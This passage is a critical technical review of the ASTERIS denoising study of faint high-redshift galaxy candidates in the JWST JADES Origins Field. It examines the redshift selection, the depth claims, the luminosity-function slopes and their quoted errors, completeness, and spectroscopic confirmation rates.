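Here $f_k$ is the measured flux in filter $k$, $\sigma_k$ its error, $t_k(z)$ the template's flux in that filter and $A$ a scaling factor. The probability of a redshift is proportional to $e^{-\chi^2/2}$. The team kept an F115W dropout if the probability of a redshift of 8 or more exceeded 50%. For F150W and F200W dropouts, the redshift thresholds were 11 and 15, respectively. They then looked at every remaining source and removed those affected by image artefacts or bright neighbours.

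A 50% threshold is lenient because it admits sources with nearly even odds of being nearby. The redshifts in the published table come from a second program that tested only values above 8, 11 or 15, depending on the filter. Because that range excludes nearby galaxies, the redshifts can't be used to identify the doubtful sources.

The fit also used only the James Webb filters. In an earlier search of the same field, *Earliest Galaxies in the JADES Origins Field* (2023), Brant Robertson and colleagues included Hubble images through five filters between 0.4 and 0.9 μm. A distant galaxy should be invisible in all five, so the Hubble images offer another way to catch nearby objects mistaken for distant galaxies. This check would be easy to add for the brighter candidates.

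### What the search found

Guo reports 162 candidate galaxies at redshifts of about 9 and above, roughly three times as many as earlier searches had found in the field, and 75% of them are new. The main comparison is with *The z≳9 galaxy UV luminosity function* (Whitler, Stark and colleagues, 2025), whose selection rules Guo's team adapted. Whitler's group searched 18 times as much sky, mostly in shallower images.

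| Redshift | Galaxies vanish from | ASTERIS, 9.08 square arcminutes | Whitler and colleagues, 163.5 square arcminutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 9 to 12 | F115W | 125 | 309 |
| about 12 to 16 | F150W | 33 | 63 |
| about 16 to 22.5 | F200W | 4 | 0 |

Robertson's group found eight candidates at redshifts of 11.5 to 15 in the Origins Field and none between 15 and 20. The ASTERIS list has about 31 candidates in the lower range. Two of its entries, 40044 and 14642, are only 0.04 arcseconds apart and have almost the same redshift, so they are probably one source listed twice.

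The new candidates are mostly very faint. Astronomers compare the true brightness of galaxies using absolute magnitude, the magnitude an object would have from a standard distance of 32.6 light years. For these galaxies, they measure it in ultraviolet light at 0.15 μm and call it $M_{UV}$. At redshift 10, the apparent magnitude is about $M_{UV} + 47.5$. The faintest candidates have an $M_{UV}$ of about −16, or an apparent magnitude of 31.5, which is one magnitude fainter than earlier searches reached.

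Guo states that ASTERIS recovered every distant galaxy in the field with a confirmed redshift, and every candidate that more than one earlier study had reported. If 25% of its 162 candidates were already known, it recovered about 40 earlier candidates. If earlier studies had found a third as many candidates as ASTERIS, they had found about 54. These proportions are rounded, but they suggest that a dozen or so earlier candidates, each reported by only one study, are missing from the new list. ASTERIS may have shown that they are nearby galaxies, or it may have missed distant ones.

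### From redshift 9.45 to 2.08

Denoising can remove a candidate as well as add one. In the ordinary stack, one source had an S/N below 2 in F090W, so it counted as undetected in that filter, and its best-fitting redshift was 9.45. After denoising, its S/N in F090W was 4.7 and its best-fitting redshift fell to 2.08.

A galaxy at redshift 9.45 has its Lyman break at 1.27 μm. The F090W filter collects light at about 0.9 μm, well short of the break, so a real detection in that filter would rule out the high redshift. At redshift 2.08, light observed at 1.27 μm was emitted at 0.41 μm, where a Balmer break is expected. At that redshift, the source would be a nearby dwarf galaxy with an $M_{UV}$ of only −11.1.

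This is a good argument for denoising the blue filters if the new signal in F090W is real. No spectrum has confirmed or ruled out that signal, and an S/N of 4.7 in a denoised image may be weaker evidence than the same S/N in a stack. Guo and colleagues also don't say how many candidates they rejected in this way.

The opposite error is harder to notice. A network that pulls doubtful signals towards a flat background could erase the faint blue light of a nearby galaxy, which would then be mistaken for a dropout. The tests with artificial stars showed no systematic dimming, but they stopped at magnitude 31.5. A candidate of magnitude 30.5 in F150W must be fainter than 31.8 in F115W to pass the colour cut, and fainter still in F090W to count as invisible. Selecting such a candidate therefore depends on fluxes fainter than any the team tested.

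### The candidate at redshift 17.08

ASTERIS also revealed a source that doesn't appear in the ordinary stack. It is visible in F277W and redder filters but not in F200W. If its redshift is 17.08, its Lyman break lies at 2.20 μm and its light left about 220 million years after the Big Bang.

The fit gives a 90% probability that the redshift is at least 8. The best alternative is a dwarf galaxy at redshift 2.1, with about 25 million times the Sun's mass and so much dust that less than 2% of its visible light escapes. Guo describes the high redshift as "far more probable". The 9 to 1 odds correspond to a difference of about 4.4 in $\chi^2$ if both solutions span a similar range of redshifts.

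Those odds are sensitive to the error bars. Doubling every error divides the difference in $\chi^2$ by four, which lowers the odds from 9:1 to about 1.7:1, a probability of 63%. The team estimated the errors from empty denoised sky, which may understate the uncertainty at a faint source.

The odds also depend on the assumption that both kinds of galaxy are equally common, because the team gave EAZY no information about how rare each is. If dusty dwarfs with these colours were nine times as common as galaxies at redshift 17, the odds would be even.

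Searches at these redshifts are known to pick up other objects by mistake. Castellano and colleagues initially selected 12 objects between redshifts 15 and 20 from several James Webb surveys. One was a temporary flare that had appeared between observations. The six with spectra were all nearer galaxies, most of them dusty, at redshifts between about 2 and 7. The other five have no spectrum, and their colours fit both a high and a low redshift. The search found no candidate in the JADES images of GOODS-South, the region that contains the Origins Field.

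Their simulations predict fewer than 0.05 impostors per square arcminute when the required break is at least 1.5 magnitudes, and 0.1 or more when it is only 1.0 magnitude. In an area the size of the Origins Field, that means fewer than 0.5 impostors at the 1.5-magnitude threshold and about one or more at the 1.0-magnitude threshold. The ASTERIS search used a threshold of 1.3 magnitudes and accepted much fainter sources, for which the number of impostors could be higher, so all four candidates could be nearby galaxies.

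Castellano and colleagues conclude that the best remedy is to make F150W and F200W images as deep as those at longer wavelengths, and ASTERIS would help with this if its denoising works. However, F200W is a difficult filter in this field because it has only 12 exposures, which don't divide evenly into the sets of eight images that ASTERIS takes as input. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they handled this.

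### Are these the deepest images?

Announcements of ASTERIS presented its images as the deepest yet of the distant universe. This claim is based on the 5σ detection limit, which according to Guo was between magnitude 30.3 and 30.8 in earlier work, depending on the filter, and between 30.9 and 31.6 with ASTERIS. Stacking would need three to four times as much exposure to achieve the same gain of 0.6 to 0.8 magnitudes, which is smaller than the one-magnitude gain in the benchmark.

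The starting depth may have been slightly better than that. Whitler and colleagues list limits of 30.4 to 31.0 for the deepest 12 square arcminutes of their images, measured in circles of the same size. Against those limits, the gain would be 0.5 to 0.6 magnitudes, though their area isn't identical to the Origins Field.

Much of the imaging depth existed before ASTERIS. *Earliest Galaxies in the JADES Origins Field* described the JADES Origins Field as the deepest that James Webb had imaged, with up to 46 hours of exposure per filter. Other fields have since surpassed it in some filters. In *Galaxy Luminosity Functions at z∼7–10 from Four Years of JWST Observations*, Sun and Yan (2026) describe one with up to about 250,000 seconds (69 hours) of exposure in F115W, compared with 18 hours in the Origins Field.

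The claim is therefore defensible for the quoted 5σ limits, but not for the amount of light collected. The search is also incomplete at faint magnitudes, finding only about one in ten galaxies at $M_{UV}$ = −16.1 (an apparent magnitude of about 31.3).

### Counting galaxies by brightness

To turn candidates into a statement about the universe, astronomers calculate a luminosity function: the number of galaxies per cubic megaparsec at each absolute magnitude. (A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years.) They have to correct for the galaxies that the search missed. Guo and colleagues do this by giving each brightness an effective volume,

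$$V_{\text{eff}}(M) = \int \frac{dV}{dz\,d\Omega}\;C(M,z)\;\Omega\;dz$$

where $\Omega$ is the area of the field, $dV/dz\,d\Omega$ the volume of space per unit of redshift and area, and $C$ the completeness. Each galaxy then adds $1/V_{\text{eff}}$ to the density.

Sun and Yan put the volume between redshifts 8.4 and 11.3 at 5,190 cubic megaparsecs per square arcminute, or about 47,000 cubic megaparsecs for the whole field. If completeness is 10%, the effective volume is 4,700 cubic megaparsecs, and each galaxy found represents ten. If completeness were actually 5%, the density would be twice the estimate based on 10%.

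The team then fitted a Schechter function, a standard curve for such counts:

$$\Phi(M) = 0.4\ln(10)\,\Phi^*\,10^{-0.4(M-M^*)(\alpha+1)}\exp\!\left[-10^{-0.4(M-M^*)}\right]$$

$\Phi^*$ sets the overall number of galaxies. $M^*$ is the brightness beyond which they quickly become rare, and the slope $\alpha$ describes how fast their number grows towards fainter magnitudes. Guo reports a slope of −2.45 ± 0.03 for redshifts of 9 to 12 and −2.28 ± 0.02 for redshifts of 12 to 16.

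With a slope of −2.45, there are 3.8 times as many galaxies at each magnitude as at the next brighter one. Each is 2.5 times fainter, so together they emit about 1.5 times as much light as the brighter group. At any slope steeper than −2, the faintest galaxies dominate the total light, and the curve has to flatten somewhere or the total would be infinite. The light from faint galaxies matters for reionization, the period when ultraviolet light split the hydrogen between galaxies into protons and electrons. Whitler and colleagues found slopes between −2.5 and −2.3 and suggest that reionization could have been well under way by redshift 10.

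One can compare the curves directly by calculating the density they give around redshift 10. Here it is per 1,000 cubic megaparsecs and per magnitude:

| Fit | Slope | Density at $M_{UV}$ = −17 | Density at $M_{UV}$ = −16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTERIS | −2.45 | 5.3 | 20 |
| Whitler and colleagues | −2.36 | 5.6 | 20 (extrapolated) |
| Sun and Yan | −2.36 | 3.0 (extrapolated) | 10 (extrapolated) |

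The ASTERIS counts almost exactly match the curve from ordinary stacks. That is reassuring, because many false sources would raise the counts well above the curve unless another error cancelled them. The two results aren't fully independent, though, because Whitler's images include the Origins Field and the ASTERIS fit uses Whitler's value of $M^*$.

The fit by Sun and Yan gives about half the density. They define $M_{UV}$ at a slightly longer wavelength, and their curve is well tested only down to about −18.8. They also subtracted the share of false candidates that spectra had revealed, which Guo and colleagues did not do.

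### Why the slopes are less certain than they look

The quoted errors of 0.03 and 0.02 are surprisingly small for 125 and 33 candidates. If $N$ galaxies have absolute magnitudes with a standard deviation of $s$, chance alone gives the slope an error of at least about

$$\sigma_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{0.92\,s\,\sqrt{N}}$$

The published magnitudes have standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.74, so the errors on the ASTERIS slopes should be at least 0.16 and 0.26, five times and thirteen times the quoted values. Sun and Yan quote an error of 0.16 for their slope, from a parent sample of 2,396 galaxies. With realistic errors, the ASTERIS slopes are consistent with each other and with both independent values, but they don't narrow the range of possible slopes.

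Guo and colleagues held $M^*$ fixed at −20.32 because they had too few bright galaxies to measure it. For galaxies between −18 and −16, moving $M^*$ to −21 would change the slope by only about 0.03.

Cosmic variance adds an estimated uncertainty of roughly 20%. Galaxies cluster, so one small field may contain more or fewer than average. This mostly shifts the whole curve up or down and has less effect on its slope.

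Completeness is a more serious concern. The team added artificial galaxies with realistic shapes and colours to the images, 200,000 to test detection and 1.26 million to test the colour selection. They recovered at most about 78% of them because some overlap with other objects. According to the supplement, they placed these galaxies on cutouts of the finished mosaics, but it doesn't mention denoising the cutouts with ASTERIS afterwards. If the mosaics were already denoised, the test doesn't account for real galaxies that the network erases, and the true completeness in the faintest bin is below 10%.

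The artificial galaxies also all had redshifts of 7 or more, so they can be used to measure how many distant galaxies the search misses, but not how many nearby ones it mistakes for distant ones. If these nearby galaxies made up a constant share of the sample, correcting for them would lower the curve without changing its slope. But their share probably rises towards the detection limit. If it rose from zero at magnitude −18 to 50% at −16, the true slope would be about −2.07 instead of −2.45.

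### Training on the same field

According to the team's list of training data, the network trained on exposures of the Origins Field in 12 of the 14 filters, from all of NIRCam's detectors. The exceptions are F200W and F356W, which have too few exposures. (F277W is on the list even though its 15 exposures are one short of the 16 that training needs.)

If the network memorised the real galaxies in the field, it would do little harm, because they should appear in its output. But there is a risk that it also memorised leftover background.

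The F356W and F200W filters partly guard against false detections. Every candidate needs an S/N above 2 in F356W, and every F115W or F150W dropout also needs it in F200W. If the network had memorised a false source in F277W and F444W, that source would not be expected to appear at the same position in F356W. Random noise is also unlikely to pass, because it would have to produce a bump at the same position in several filters. Most candidates are therefore probably real objects, but their distances are less certain.

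The safeguard doesn't work for the filters in which a candidate has to be invisible, because those filters (F090W, F115W and F150W) were all in the training data.

### What spectra say about such candidates

By early December 2026, no published spectra of the new ASTERIS candidates had been found. Sun and Yan list the F115W dropouts in GOODS-South that have secure spectra, and none of their positions matches an ASTERIS candidate. The best available guide to the candidates' reliability is therefore how often spectra confirm similar candidates from ordinary images.

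Of the 99 F115W dropouts with secure redshifts in the whole sample, 32 lie below redshift 8.4. Thirteen of these are between redshifts 2.0 and 2.7, where the Balmer break falls in the right filters to look like a Lyman break. Seven others are distant galaxies just below the boundary, at redshifts of 8.19 to 8.39.

The rate varied a lot between fields. In the shallow UDS field, 16 of 25 galaxies were too near. In GOODS-South, where the images are deeper, only 2 of 19 were, one of them at redshift 8.39. This favours ASTERIS, whose candidates come from one of the deepest parts of GOODS-South. However, the rate also depended on brightness. It was lowest, at 14%, near $M_{UV}$ = −19.3 and rose to 33% near −18.8, though the higher figure is based on only nine galaxies. Nearly all the ASTERIS candidates are fainter than this, and the rate at their brightness is unknown.

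Redshift fitting is an imperfect way to select distant galaxies. When Sun and Yan used EAZY to remove nearer objects from their F115W dropouts, about 25% of the remaining objects were still too near, and the fit had rejected about 25% of the genuine distant galaxies. They attribute this to the templates, which don't yet represent real galaxies well enough.

The other large test is CAPERS, a James Webb programme that took spectra of candidates from many different searches. Donnan, Dickinson and colleagues (2026), in *JWST CAPERS*, obtained secure redshifts for 183 of them and confirmed 48 at redshift 8.5 or above, the highest at 12.98. The success rate is low partly because the programme deliberately included doubtful candidates to test which selection rules work.

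In CAPERS, agreement between searches was a good predictor of whether a candidate had the right redshift. About 7% of the candidates selected by only one search did, compared with about 100% of those selected by at least five. Three-quarters of the ASTERIS candidates appear in no earlier search, but it would be unfair to apply the 7% to them, because other groups had usually been able to see the single-search candidates in CAPERS in similar images and had not selected them. Many of the ASTERIS candidates are too faint to show clearly in ordinary stacks.

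When Donnan and colleagues adjusted their redshift fits for how rare bright galaxies are at high redshift, the success rate rose from about 35% to 77%. They also kept more of the genuine galaxies than with strict cuts on S/N and $\chi^2$. The ASTERIS team could rerun its own fits with such a correction without any new observations.

Gravitational lensing lets astronomers count equally faint galaxies without denoising, because a galaxy cluster magnifies whatever lies behind it. GLIMPSE observed a cluster for this purpose, but Guo and colleagues don't include its counts in their comparison. Lensed counts can also be unreliable at the faint end. Sun and Yan used two other clusters, and at redshift 7.4 they excluded their three faintest bins, which contain only magnified galaxies, because the completeness was too unreliable and there were too few spectra. At redshift 10, their uncorrected density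 falls about sixtyfold between $M_{UV}$ = −17.3 and −16.8, almost certainly because the search missed most of the galaxies at the fainter magnitude.

Spectra of the faintest ASTERIS candidates will be hard to get. By the square-root law, a galaxy of magnitude 31 needs about 250 times the exposure of one of magnitude 28. Spectra of the brighter candidates are feasible, since James Webb has already confirmed a galaxy of magnitude 30.2 in GOODS-South at redshift 8.75, and several dozen ASTERIS candidates are at least that bright.
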